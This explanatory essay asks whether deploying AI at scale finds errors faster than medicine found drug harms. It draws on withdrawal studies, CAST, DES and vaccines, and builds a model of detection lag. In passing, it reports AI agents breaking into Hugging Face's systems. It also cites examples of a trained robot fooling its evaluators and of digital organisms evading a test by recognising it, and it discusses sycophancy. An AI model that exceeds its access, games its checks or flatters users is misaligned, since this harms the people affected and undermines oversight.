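# Does deployment at scale reveal AI errors faster than human institutions find theirs?

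## The two views and how speed of discovery is measured

AI companies can release a new version of a product such as a chatbot to millions of people within days, record much of what happens, and replace that version overnight. Medicine moves more slowly. One widely sold painkiller raised its users' risk of heart attack for about five years before its maker withdrew it, while the company behind a popular chatbot reversed a faulty update in less than a week. Optimists think this contrast is typical and expect flaws in AI systems to be found far sooner than doctors and drug regulators found the harms of medical treatments. Critics answer that a flaw can do a great deal of damage before it is found, because new versions reach so many people so quickly, and that some flaws may never be found.

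In this comparison, an error is system behaviour that harms or misleads people and that the system's makers did not intend. The medical counterpart is iatrogenic harm, which is harm from a treatment meant to help. Misuse is a separate category, since a spammer who gets a chatbot to write advertisements for fake pills may be exploiting a product that works exactly as its designers planned. Companies often discuss errors and misuse together, so a reader of their evidence has to separate them.

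### Learning from use

The optimistic argument rests on four premises.

1. Many users expose rare faults. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will almost certainly escape testers who hold ten thousand of them, while a product that carries fifty million conversations a day will produce it about fifty times a day.
2. Telemetry records the faults. Telemetry is the data a product records automatically about its own use, such as ratings, error counts and session length.
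3. Releases are frequent, so a company can soon try a remedy and see whether it works. It may run an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Or it may use a staged release, giving a change to a small share of users first (engineers often call this group the canary) and widening it if nothing goes wrong.
4. One fix repairs every copy. A chatbot runs on its maker's computers, and a change there reaches everyone who uses it. A health service that learns of a bad surgical technique has to retrain its surgeons.

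AI companies call the corresponding practice iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public partly to learn from their use and correct them. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early and detailed account. OpenAI had begun giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020. It had prepared for political disinformation, and it capped the length of the text its models would produce because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed that such caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and staff came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. They also caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, some in ways the company had not foreseen, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

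This is decent evidence that use turns up things that analysis misses, but weak evidence about speed. OpenAI didn't say how long any of the misuse went on before staff noticed it, the cases are mostly misuse rather than error, and the company was judging its own policy. OpenAI did acknowledge that its internal studies of social impact had often left it with more questions than before, and it ended the post by asking what kinds of safety incident it might still be failing to detect.

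OpenAI explains the reasoning behind the practice in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If AI advanced in one sudden jump, developers could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one. The company now expects a series of small steps, and therefore sees learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. This approach depends heavily on how well the lessons carry over, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

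Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the strongest version of the claim in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that iterative deployment is the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks emerge only when a product is used in the outside world. Greg Brockman, the company's president, added that he found the alternative OpenAI had once debated, building systems with no real-world exposure until they were finished, far more frightening. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and California's attorney general had just sued over the break-in. Altman described such incidents as learning experiences, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relayed the remarks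 from the New York Times. Even if no other way is known, iterative deployment may not be enough, and Altman had written in *Our principles* (2026) in April that OpenAI did not intend it to be its only safety strategy.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, applies the idea to the rules that govern products. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of ways a reactor core could be damaged, and drug approval generally requires studies of predefined indicators of health. AI has no such settled list, and research alone could take decades to produce one. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to publish rough "if-then commitments" early and revise them with experience. Under such a commitment, a company adds certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. His proposal is about how to develop risk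 management, and he does not claim that releasing a product reveals its errors. He also notes that companies had so far made few public revisions, which suggests that releasing early is easier than iterating. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and has a financial interest in both companies.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made the general case decades earlier. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear. Banning the sale of a drug is an example of anticipation, while an industry able to invent new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy because people who are not allowed to make errors cannot learn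 from them. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, he argued that a free society lets very large numbers of people take small risks with the unknown, and the harm some of them suffer reveals the danger before society has committed to a response. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written within days of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky denied that the breakdown refuted him.

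His forays are small and separate, but a chatbot launch may be neither, depending on the error. Each conversation is a separate trial if only certain odd questions trigger the fault, whereas a fault in every answer makes the whole launch a single trial involving every user.

### Damage before discovery

The opposing argument starts from the same facts about scale. A system that works faster than people also makes mistakes faster. An AI agent with permission to send messages or delete files can finish a harmful job before anyone reads the first alert. In that case, even a detection time that would be considered very fast in medicine is too slow to prevent the harm.

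Copying makes this worse because every copy of an AI model has the same habits. The result is correlated error, where the same mistake happens in many places at once because they use the same or similar systems. Surgeons differ, so when one has a dangerous habit, the hospital can compare that surgeon's results with those of others, and most patients are treated by someone else. An update to an AI model can repair or break every copy overnight.

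Some harms don't appear in the data. Suppose a chatbot gives a tenant confident, wrong advice about a lease. The tenant rates the answer highly and loses a deposit eight months later, but telemetry for that conversation shows only a satisfied customer. Diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that no single case looks like evidence of a fault, is hard to see because each person loses too little to complain. Repeated revision may even hide a problem if a company keeps the versions users rate highest and so selects for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

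Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, raised a more basic objection. Rules for ordinary products assume that a firm builds something, someone checks it, and harm comes mainly after release. A faulty brake line, for example, is little danger to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa gave two reasons why advanced AI does not fit this sequence. First, nobody can yet judge reliably from tests of a finished system how it will behave in use. In one of his examples, a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it. In another, digital organisms in an experiment evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, which got them past the researcher's filter. Second, a capable system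 can do serious harm during development if it gains influence outside the environment where its makers train and test it. Korzekwa granted that product-safety rules may still help in combination with other measures.

A defender of iterative deployment can reply that misleading tests are exactly why real use is necessary. Harm during development is harder for that view to address, because a company cannot rely on release to reveal damage that comes before it. The Hugging Face break-in gives this worry some support. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, the California suit alleges that OpenAI failed to contain experimental systems adequately, which OpenAI disputes. Altman has moved towards Korzekwa's position. In a September 2026 statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that earlier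 safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to development. He said OpenAI had begun writing explicit "safety cases" before training runs likely to raise a model's abilities substantially.

Wildavsky, too, allowed exceptions. His publisher, Routledge, notes that he agreed society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had already described anticipation as necessary when people see their surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe. They must then foresee the difficulties from which they could not recover. Altman made a similar distinction in October 2026. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his view that the world must accept some harms from AI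 but not catastrophic risks. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November went further and proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

Hardly anyone defends pure trial and error. People disagree about how many AI errors are recoverable, and whether anyone can tell in advance which ones are. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* outlines a school of thought that regards AI as "normal technology" and expects society to have a chance to adapt and conventional policy to work. People who hold this view can accept more trials than someone who expects a single escape to be irreversible.

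### Five steps and two lags

Suppose an update makes a chatbot misstate the dose of a children's fever medicine. Five things have to happen before the error is fully corrected. The first is exposure: parents ask about that medicine. The second is a signal, such as a complaint, a low rating or a jump in an error count. The third is attribution, which means tracing the problem to the change or system that caused it. Here, staff must establish that the update is at fault and not the wording of one parent's question. The fourth is a decision to act by someone with authority, perhaps against pressure to keep an update that users otherwise like. The fifth is the fix, which includes restoring the old version to protect parents who ask later and warning those who have already written down the wrong dose.

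The conditions that the optimistic view relies on speed up some of these steps, but not the decision. Wide use speeds exposure, telemetry supplies signals, and central control shortens the technical part of the fix. A/B tests and staged releases help with attribution, provided the harm shows up in something the company measures.

Detection lag is the time from the start of an error to the moment someone able to act recognises it as an error. Correction lag is the time from that recognition to the moment the fix has reached everyone affected. If the error starts at time *t₀*, recognition comes at *t₁* and the fix is complete at *t₂*, then

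detection lag = *t₁* − *t₀*, and correction lag = *t₂* − *t₁*.

The boundary between the detection lag and the correction lag can fall at different steps. A company may know that its chatbot's dosage answers are wrong before it knows why, in which case some of the work of tracing the cause belongs to the correction lag. If a pharmacist spots the wrong dose on the first day, the detection lag continues until somebody who can change the chatbot hears about it.

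### Three measures that can disagree

Calendar time to discovery is the obvious measure of speed, and the one that favours software. A second measure is the number of people harmed before discovery. In the simplest case, where *N* people use a product, a fraction *h* of them come to harm each day, and detection takes *D* days, that number is

*H* = *N* × *h* × *D*.

Take invented figures. A drug goes to 10,000 new patients a year, harms 1% of them, and its makers need five years to notice: 500 people harmed. A chatbot has 100 million users, an error harms one in 10,000 of them each day, and the company notices in three days: 30,000 people harmed. The company was about 600 times faster and the toll was 60 times larger. (The injuries may of course be far milder, which a count of heads does not show.)

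The remaining measure is the share of errors that anyone ever discovers. It can only be estimated, because the total includes errors nobody knows about, but ignoring it can make a poor detector look like a fast one. For example, suppose a company's products contain 100 errors. Staff find each of the 40 that crash the program in a day, but none of the 60 that quietly mislead people. The average detection lag for known errors is one day. If the company looks harder and finds one of the quiet errors after two years, the average rises to about 19 days, even though the company has become better at finding errors.

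Published figures are also hard to compare because they often measure the time between different steps. Suppose the faulty dosage update goes live on 1 March. The first complaint arrives on 6 March, staff recognise the error on 9 March and restore the old version on 10 March, and the last affected parent gets a warning on 24 March. The company could truthfully report one day (recognition to restoration), three days (complaint to recognition), eight days (release to recognition) or 23 days (release to final warning). If a drug's time from first sale to withdrawal is compared with a software company's time from alarm to restoration, the comparison includes the period of unnoticed harm only for the drug.

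## How long medicine took to find its own harms

Most of what researchers know about medicine's delays comes from drugs that left the market, because the dates of withdrawals are on public record. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, assembled a much larger collection than anyone before them. They searched the World Health Organization's lists of banned and restricted products, the websites of national regulators and the standard reference books on side effects for every medicine that a maker or regulator had withdrawn anywhere since 1950 because of a suspected harmful reaction. They found 644 products and excluded 96 that were herbal or over-the-counter, 75 withdrawn for purely commercial reasons and 11 others, which left 462.

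For each product, the researchers tried to find the year of three events: its launch, the first published report of the reaction that later led to its withdrawal, and its first withdrawal in any country. The year of the first report is the hardest to establish. A correction by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2019) moved the first report for iophendylate from 1975 back to 1945. Missing an early report like that makes medicine look slow to notice a harm and quick to act on it, when the opposite was true.

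The median time from launch to first report was 8 years, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the drugs) of 2 to 20 years. The median time from first report to first withdrawal was 6 years, with a range of 1 to 15, and the median time from launch to withdrawal was 18 years. The first two medians need not add up to the third because the data are so lopsided.

The first gap covers exposure and the signal. The next 6 years cover attribution, the decision and the start of the fix, so they can't be counted as either a detection lag or a correction lag. A journal can publish a case report before anyone able to withdraw the drug has recognised the harm. A regulator may have missed the report, doubted it, or believed it and hesitated, and the dates would be the same in all three cases.

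First reports of harm have come sooner for newer drugs, but the gap between report and withdrawal has not shrunk consistently, and an early first report did not predict a quick withdrawal. Onakpoya and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to judge whether a drug caused the harm and because regulators act inconsistently. They see some improvement since the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s. From 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of all the withdrawals they studied.

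A drug launched in 2005 could enter a collection that ends in 2014 only if its harm was reported and the drug withdrawn in less than ten years, so slower cases among recent drugs are missing. This makes the harms of newer drugs seem to have been found and acted on faster than they were. The apparent speed-up in first reports is therefore somewhat doubtful, while the lack of a clear speed-up in withdrawals is more convincing, because the method was biased towards finding one.

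The evidence for most withdrawals was thin. For 330 of the 462 products (71%, though the paper's abstract gives 72%), the best evidence was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 withdrawals. Reliance on case reports has declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of the 26 launched since 2000.

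Withdrawals also varied by country, because each country decides for itself whether a drug stays on sale. Only 43 of the products were withdrawn everywhere, while 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Metamizole, a painkiller, is an extreme case in Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, and Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

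### Why worldwide withdrawals were faster

*Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), by the same three authors, examined 353 products launched since 1950 and withdrawn in at least one country by June 2015. Forty of them had been withdrawn from every country where they were sold. The median time from first report to withdrawal was 1 year, with a range of 0 to 43 years, and the delay was shorter for more recent drugs. The table compares the two studies, with medians in years and interquartile ranges in brackets.

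| Products | Launch to first report | First report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 462 | 8 (2–20) | 6 (1–15) | 18 (6–34) |
| Those of the 462 launched after 1960 | 4 (1–10) | 3 (0–8) | 10 (3–19) |
| The 40 withdrawn worldwide | 4 (2–8) | 1 (0–5.8) | 4 (1–12.5) |

Part of the difference is age. The 462 include remedies that doctors used long before modern drug regulation, and leaving out everything launched before 1960 cuts the median delay from 6 years to 3. The worldwide group was also deadlier, with deaths behind 68% of its withdrawals compared with 25% in the larger collection. But deaths did not always lead to quick withdrawal. In their 2015 study of drugs withdrawn because of deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues found that 38 of the 81 launched after 1950 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

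Who made the decision probably mattered as much. Manufacturers started about two-thirds of the worldwide withdrawals. A manufacturer can stop selling a drug everywhere, while a regulator controls one country or region. In 39 of the 40 cases, the drug was gone from every market within a year of its first withdrawal.

The sample of worldwide withdrawals also tends to leave out disputed drugs, which are usually slower to be withdrawn, because a drug is withdrawn everywhere only if nobody with the power to keep it thinks it worth keeping. The shortening over time is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all worldwide withdrawals came after 1980. Even among these drugs, the time to the first withdrawal in any country showed no consistent trend. The 1-year figure therefore describes cases where the evidence is stark and one company can act on it.

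The regulator's own deliberation takes up only a small part of the longer delays. *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions* (Lane, Lynn and Shakir, 2018) covers the formal reviews of 18 medicines, excluding vaccines, whose licences European regulators withdrew, revoked or suspended for safety reasons between July 2012 and December 2016. The median review took 204.5 days, the quickest 93, and the slowest, of the antifungal drug ketoconazole, 756. European law had changed in 2012 partly to speed up these decisions. Reviews got slightly shorter over the period, but the drop was well within what chance would produce (P = 0.87).

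Seven months is slow for a software company, but these 18 medicines had been on sale for a median of 36.5 years before the decision, and much of that time had passed before anyone opened a review. A review of this kind can begin only after somebody reports a problem and an official takes the report seriously.

### Reports that doctors never file

After a drug goes on sale, signals of harm come mainly from spontaneous reporting. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused a problem sends a report to the manufacturer or a national centre, where staff look for unusual clusters. The system covers every drug and every patient, including the old and the very ill whom trials often exclude. But it depends on someone suspecting the drug, and the centre usually doesn't know how many people took the drug without trouble.

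Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found, for example by following patients closely, with the reports doctors had sent in. The median under-reporting rate was 94% (interquartile range 82% to 98%). In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

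According to surveys cited by Onakpoya and colleagues, doctors fail to report suspected drug reactions because they don't know how to use the reporting system, forget, lack time, have conflicts of interest or aren't sure the drug was to blame. This last reason makes it especially hard to link harms to drugs. If doctors missed reports at random, the reporting centre would still receive a small but representative sample, but because they hold back when they are unsure, it is least likely to receive reports of reactions that resemble ordinary illness.

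### Two slow discoveries

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) uncovered such a harm. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats afterwards, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. Earlier trials had been too small to show whether they did, according to Wiki Journal Club. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 for more serious rhythm disorders, but doctors soon used them widely for milder ones.

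Lack of exposure therefore did not delay the discovery. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. Some of them were dying, which was in a sense a signal, but doctors did not attribute the deaths to the drugs. They already feared that these heart patients would die suddenly, so when one did, they had no reason to suspect the tablets.

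CAST could separate the two causes because it randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. Enrolment began in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised only those whose extra beats had responded. On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results. Maloney recounts that the board was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count of deaths in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) was 63 of 755 against 26 of 743.

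Those death rates, about 7.7% and 3.0% over an average of ten months, explain why practising doctors had missed the effect. A cardiologist with 20 such patients would expect 0.6 deaths in that time without the drugs and 1.5 with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The heart monitor was also misleading, because it showed that the treatment had done what the doctor wanted, much like a satisfaction score that stays high while a chatbot's users come to harm.

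Once the board had seen the figures, the investigators stopped the two drugs within the trial that month, and by 26 April the warning was on the front page of the New York Times. Many doctors were furious that their patients had heard the news at the same time as they did. Maloney reports the official defence that informing doctors first would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths. The last step still depended on individual doctors, whom the FDA and the companies asked to contact every patient on the drugs. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, which showed no clear excess of deaths at that point. They stopped in August 1991, when it too had produced excess deaths.

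The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) took far longer to find. Doctors gave this synthetic oestrogen to pregnant women from the 1940s onwards, hoping to prevent miscarriage, and several million American women and their children were exposed. The mothers noticed nothing wrong, and their babies generally seemed healthy. DES caused a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix in some of the daughters, but it appeared only in their teens and early twenties, so for two decades there was no sign of it to report.

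Doctors eventually linked DES to cancer from very few cases. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw a handful of young women with a cancer they normally expected in much older women. One patient's mother suggested that DES might be responsible. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) compared eight patients with 32 other young women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the other 32 mothers had. The paper appeared in April 1971, and in November the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing the drug to pregnant women. Some European doctors kept prescribing it to them for several more years.

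So few cases were enough to reveal the harm because the tumour was almost unknown at that age. The risk to an exposed daughter was only about 1 in 1,000. If DES had raised the rate of a common cancer by the same amount, the Boston cluster would not have stood out.

Withdrawing DES in 1971 did nothing for women already exposed before birth, who needed regular examinations for years afterwards. Much of this exposure was avoidable long before anyone could have recognised the cancer risk. In 1953, a randomised trial led by William Dieckmann at the University of Chicago found that DES didn't prevent miscarriage, but doctors failed to act on the result and kept prescribing the drug for another 18 years.

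### Two fast discoveries

The same institutions have worked much faster on vaccines. On 31 August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 given a placebo had developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. That difference could easily have been due to chance. Officials added the condition to the product's leaflet and watched for it in the national system for reporting vaccine reactions.

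By early July 1999, after around 1.5 million doses, the system held 15 reports. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 cases would have occurred within a week of vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. Only 11 of the reported infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose given in the period the CDC was counting, so the reports alone showed no excess. But CDC staff knew that many cases go unreported, and early data from Minnesota and a large health plan in California pointed to a raised risk. On 16 July, ten and a half months after the vaccine's approval, the CDC recommended that doctors suspend its use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later research put the risk at very roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated.

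The pause of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine came faster still. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause after six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that normally help clots form. One had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, so the agencies acted on fewer than one known case per million doses.

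The main trial had included about 44,000 people, roughly half of whom received the vaccine. One of the vaccinated participants had such a clot in 2020. The company paused the trial, found no clear evidence that its vaccine was the cause, and resumed. Investigators could learn very little from a single case. More cases appeared during mass vaccination, and investigators could recognise them because on 7 April European regulators had described a similar combination of clots and low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Providers giving the vaccine under its emergency authorisation were also legally required to report serious illnesses that followed, whether or not they blamed the injection.

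Besides preventing new cases, the pause let the agencies warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, might make this condition worse. By 23 April they knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and they lifted the pause that day but added a warning. They had learned of nine of those cases in the previous ten days, which suggests that publicity can greatly increase reporting.

These vaccines are good evidence for the optimists' first premise, that wide use exposes rare faults, but the evidence comes from a human institution, which didn't need telemetry to find the harms. Both harms were also distinctive, severe and close in time to the injection, and officials were already looking for them. The harm from DES appeared only when the daughters of women who took it grew up, so giving it to more women would have harmed more people without shortening that delay. Quick withdrawal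 is also not always the right response. American infants had no rotavirus vaccine again until 2006, and in countries where the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, a vaccine with RotaShield's risk might have saved many more lives than it took.

### What medicine can check against

Doctors found all four harms with tools that most AI products lack. CAST was a randomised trial that counted deaths. DES caused a rare cancer, and after 1971 Herbst's group kept a registry of such tumours from which researchers could estimate the risk. Death certificates exist whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so researchers can go back to them years later. American rules also give drug makers 15 days to report any reaction they hear of that is both serious and unexpected.

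An AI company can run randomised experiments, in the form of A/B tests, more cheaply than any hospital can. It also knows how many people used each version, while spontaneous reporting in medicine usually lacks the equivalent figure. But the company rarely learns what happens to users outside the product. Nobody keeps a register that links a person's conversations with a chatbot to a lost deposit or a missed diagnosis a year later. Some recent laws require developers of the most capable models to report grave incidents, but harmful everyday advice falls well below their thresholds. Medical devices that contain AI are an exception, because the rules on reporting and recalling devices apply to them.

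Many of medicine's methods for finding harm also depend on people who are independent of the seller. CAST's safety board was independent of the investigators and the manufacturers, and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government body, paid for the trial. In an A/B test, by contrast, the company that profits from the product usually chooses the measure, reads the result and decides whether to publish it.

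### What the six years leave out

The median of 6 years for medicine to find its mistakes includes only mistakes that somebody found. Without CAST or a similar trial, the deaths from encainide might never have led to a report or a withdrawal, and with no date for either, every study of delays would have left the case out. If anyone could count such harms, the measured delay would be longer, and some harms would have no end date because nobody would ever have found them.

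Other omissions make medicine look slower than it is. Fewer than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were withdrawn, according to figures that Onakpoya and colleagues cite. Regulators deal with many other problems by adding a warning or narrowing a drug's use, as they did with flecainide, which is still on sale. Some of those corrections may come much sooner than a withdrawal would. The collection also gives weight to very old remedies whose problems surfaced under institutions that no longer exist.

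The dates are imprecise because, as Onakpoya and colleagues acknowledge, they don't know how long reactions took to be published after they first occurred. They think this is unlikely to have influenced the results much, but their earlier work gives some reason to doubt that. For dithiazanine iodide, they found that only two of eight deaths had been published, and the other six appeared in a company brochure.

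Excluding commercial withdrawals creates a similar problem. European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, but its manufacturer said it had stopped selling the drug for business reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) reviewed 166 drugs that had left the American market and found that manufacturers, not the FDA, had removed 88 of them. In those cases, commercial and safety motives often overlapped, and companies often gave no exact reason. A study that excludes every withdrawal a company calls commercial will miss some harms, though nobody knows how many.

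The withdrawal studies also cover only products, and much of medicine is advice. For decades, many doctors and childcare books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. Researchers established the danger by comparing babies who had died with babies who had not, and deaths fell steeply after health authorities reversed the advice in the early 1990s. The figures above don't include this episode because there was no product to withdraw. Chatbot errors are also mostly bad advice, and the 6-year median is a poor guide to how quickly medicine has found errors of that kind.

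## How many users it takes to see an error

A chatbot that handles 50 million conversations a day would take a little over three hours to reach 6.8 million, the number of vaccine doses given before the Johnson & Johnson pause, so an equally rare fault should show up far sooner. A simple model, made for this comparison with invented numbers, illustrates how much sooner, and how many people would be harmed first.

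Suppose an error strikes with probability *p* each time somebody uses a product, and people use the product *U* times a day. The error then causes *pU* cases a day. Somebody recognises and reports only a share *r* of those cases, and staff act after *k* reports. Since *rpU* reports arrive each day,

detection lag = *k* / (*rpU*) days.

If each case harms a different person, *pU* people come to harm on each of those days, so

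people harmed before detection = *pU* × *k* / (*rpU*) = *k* / *r*.

The number of uses cancels out, so a busier product collects its *k* reports sooner, but the same number of people are harmed first. If the error then continues for *F* more days until the fix is complete, it harms another *pUF* people, a number proportional to *U*.

Let *p* be 1 in 100,000, *r* 1% and *k* 10. An *r* of 1% is lower than the roughly 6% of drug reactions that doctors report. Ten reports is close to IBM's practice. Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* mentions that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. If a fix takes three days, the results are as follows.

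| Uses a day | Detection lag | Harmed before detection | Harmed during the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 days (27 years) | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 100 days | 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 million | 1 day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 day (2.4 hours) | 1,000 | 30,000 |

An error in the largest product is detected 100,000 times faster than one in the smallest, but it still harms 31 times as many people. The harm done before detection equals the harm done between detection and correction when the two stages take the same time, which happens here at about 33 million uses a day. Above that size, most victims are harmed after the company knows about the error. At a billion uses a day, doubling the share of cases that people report would spare 500 people, while cutting the time to fix the error from three days to three hours would spare almost 29,000.

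This comparison is a little unfair to the large product, which also does 100,000 times as much work. A fairer comparison is with 100,000 small services, each with 10,000 uses a day and its own error that occurs equally often. Together they also cause 10,000 cases a day. But if they don't share reports, each takes 27 years to find its error and harms 1,000 people in that time, for a total of about 100 million. The single large product harms 31,000. Pooling reports is the best argument for scale in this model, and medicine gets part of the same benefit when doctors send reports to a national centre.

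### Errors that few people report

All of this depends heavily on *r*. If only one case in 100,000 leads to a report, a million people are harmed before the tenth report arrives, which takes 100 days even for a product with a billion uses a day. If nobody reports the error, more use harms more people without revealing it.

Anderson gives a reason to think that having more users can make up for poor reporting. A software company may have a few dozen employees test a program for a year with full access to its code, then pass it to tens of thousands of outside testers who can only use it. He argues that even if a bug is 100 times harder to find from outside, the outsiders' combined effort soon far exceeds the employees'. This holds in the model for detection time, since a hundredfold rise in *U* offsets a hundredfold fall in *r*. But the number of victims before detection still rises a hundredfold,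 from 1,000 to 100,000.

Users don't recognize many of the faults they encounter. In their survey *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), Littlewood and Strigini observed that users of office software often can't tell a genuine failure from their own misunderstanding, and often blame themselves.

Experts can miss a fault in their own machine too. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) describes the Alto 2, an early computer whose memory was supposed to correct its own errors. Because of a design mistake, the correction did not work in a quarter of the memory, and the builders took two years to notice. The memory chips were fairly good and most wrong bits made no difference to the programs, so the machine seemed to work flawlessly. The builders concluded that tolerating failures is not enough and that somebody has to measure them.

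Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that a large user base improves a product on its own. They thought more users should help with reporting, but that the product would improve only if its maker had enough economic reason to act on the reports. When few customers use a function, its bugs are hard to find and hardly worth fixing. A company in that position has a high *k*, however many users it has.

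Other errors do harm that people would notice and report, but the harm takes *L* days to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe a mild version, in which a computer stores a wrong value and works properly for a long time before that value makes it fail. Reports can't begin until the harm appears, so the detection lag becomes *L* + *k* / (*rpU*), and by then the error has reached *pUL* + *k* / *r* people. Having more users shortens the wait for reports but doesn't shorten *L*. For the tenant who loses a deposit eight months after bad advice from a chatbot, *L* is about 240 days. That delay adds 24 misled people at a service with 10,000 uses a day, and 2.4 million at one with a billion.

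### Harm that happens anyway

Ten reports are enough only if staff can tell that they come from the same error. Suppose the product also draws one similar complaint per 10,000 uses for unrelated reasons. At a billion uses a day, that is 100,000 complaints, and the error adds only 100. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size by about 316 in either direction (the square root of 100,000), so nobody would notice. The extra complaints take about 40 days to add up to twice the chance variation over the same period, and by then 400,000 people have been harmed. Even this estimate assumes that nothing else changes how often people complain.

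People also run into debt, sleep badly and receive late diagnoses without any help from a chatbot. As with the heart drugs in CAST, it takes a comparison group to find out whether a product adds to such harms, and an A/B test can supply one. Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues (2009), in *Controlled Experiments on the Web*, a practical guide to such tests, give a rule for the number of people required. If a share *b* of people suffer the harm anyway and the product raises that share by *d*, each group needs about

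*n* ≈ 16*b*(1 − *b*) / *d*² people.

The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If 1% of people would suffer the harm anyway and the product raises that by 0.1 percentage points, then *n* = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 158,000 people in each group.

Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. The error in the table harms 1 person in 100,000. If its victims looked exactly like the 1% who would suffer anyway, each group would need about 1.6 billion people, more than any company could recruit. CAST had only about 750 patients in each group, but that was plenty because the drugs raised the death rate by almost five percentage points.

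A large AI company can easily assign 158,000 users to each version of a product, but it would still have to find out what happened to them. Once everyone uses the same system, the company has no comparison group.

### What a clean record is worth

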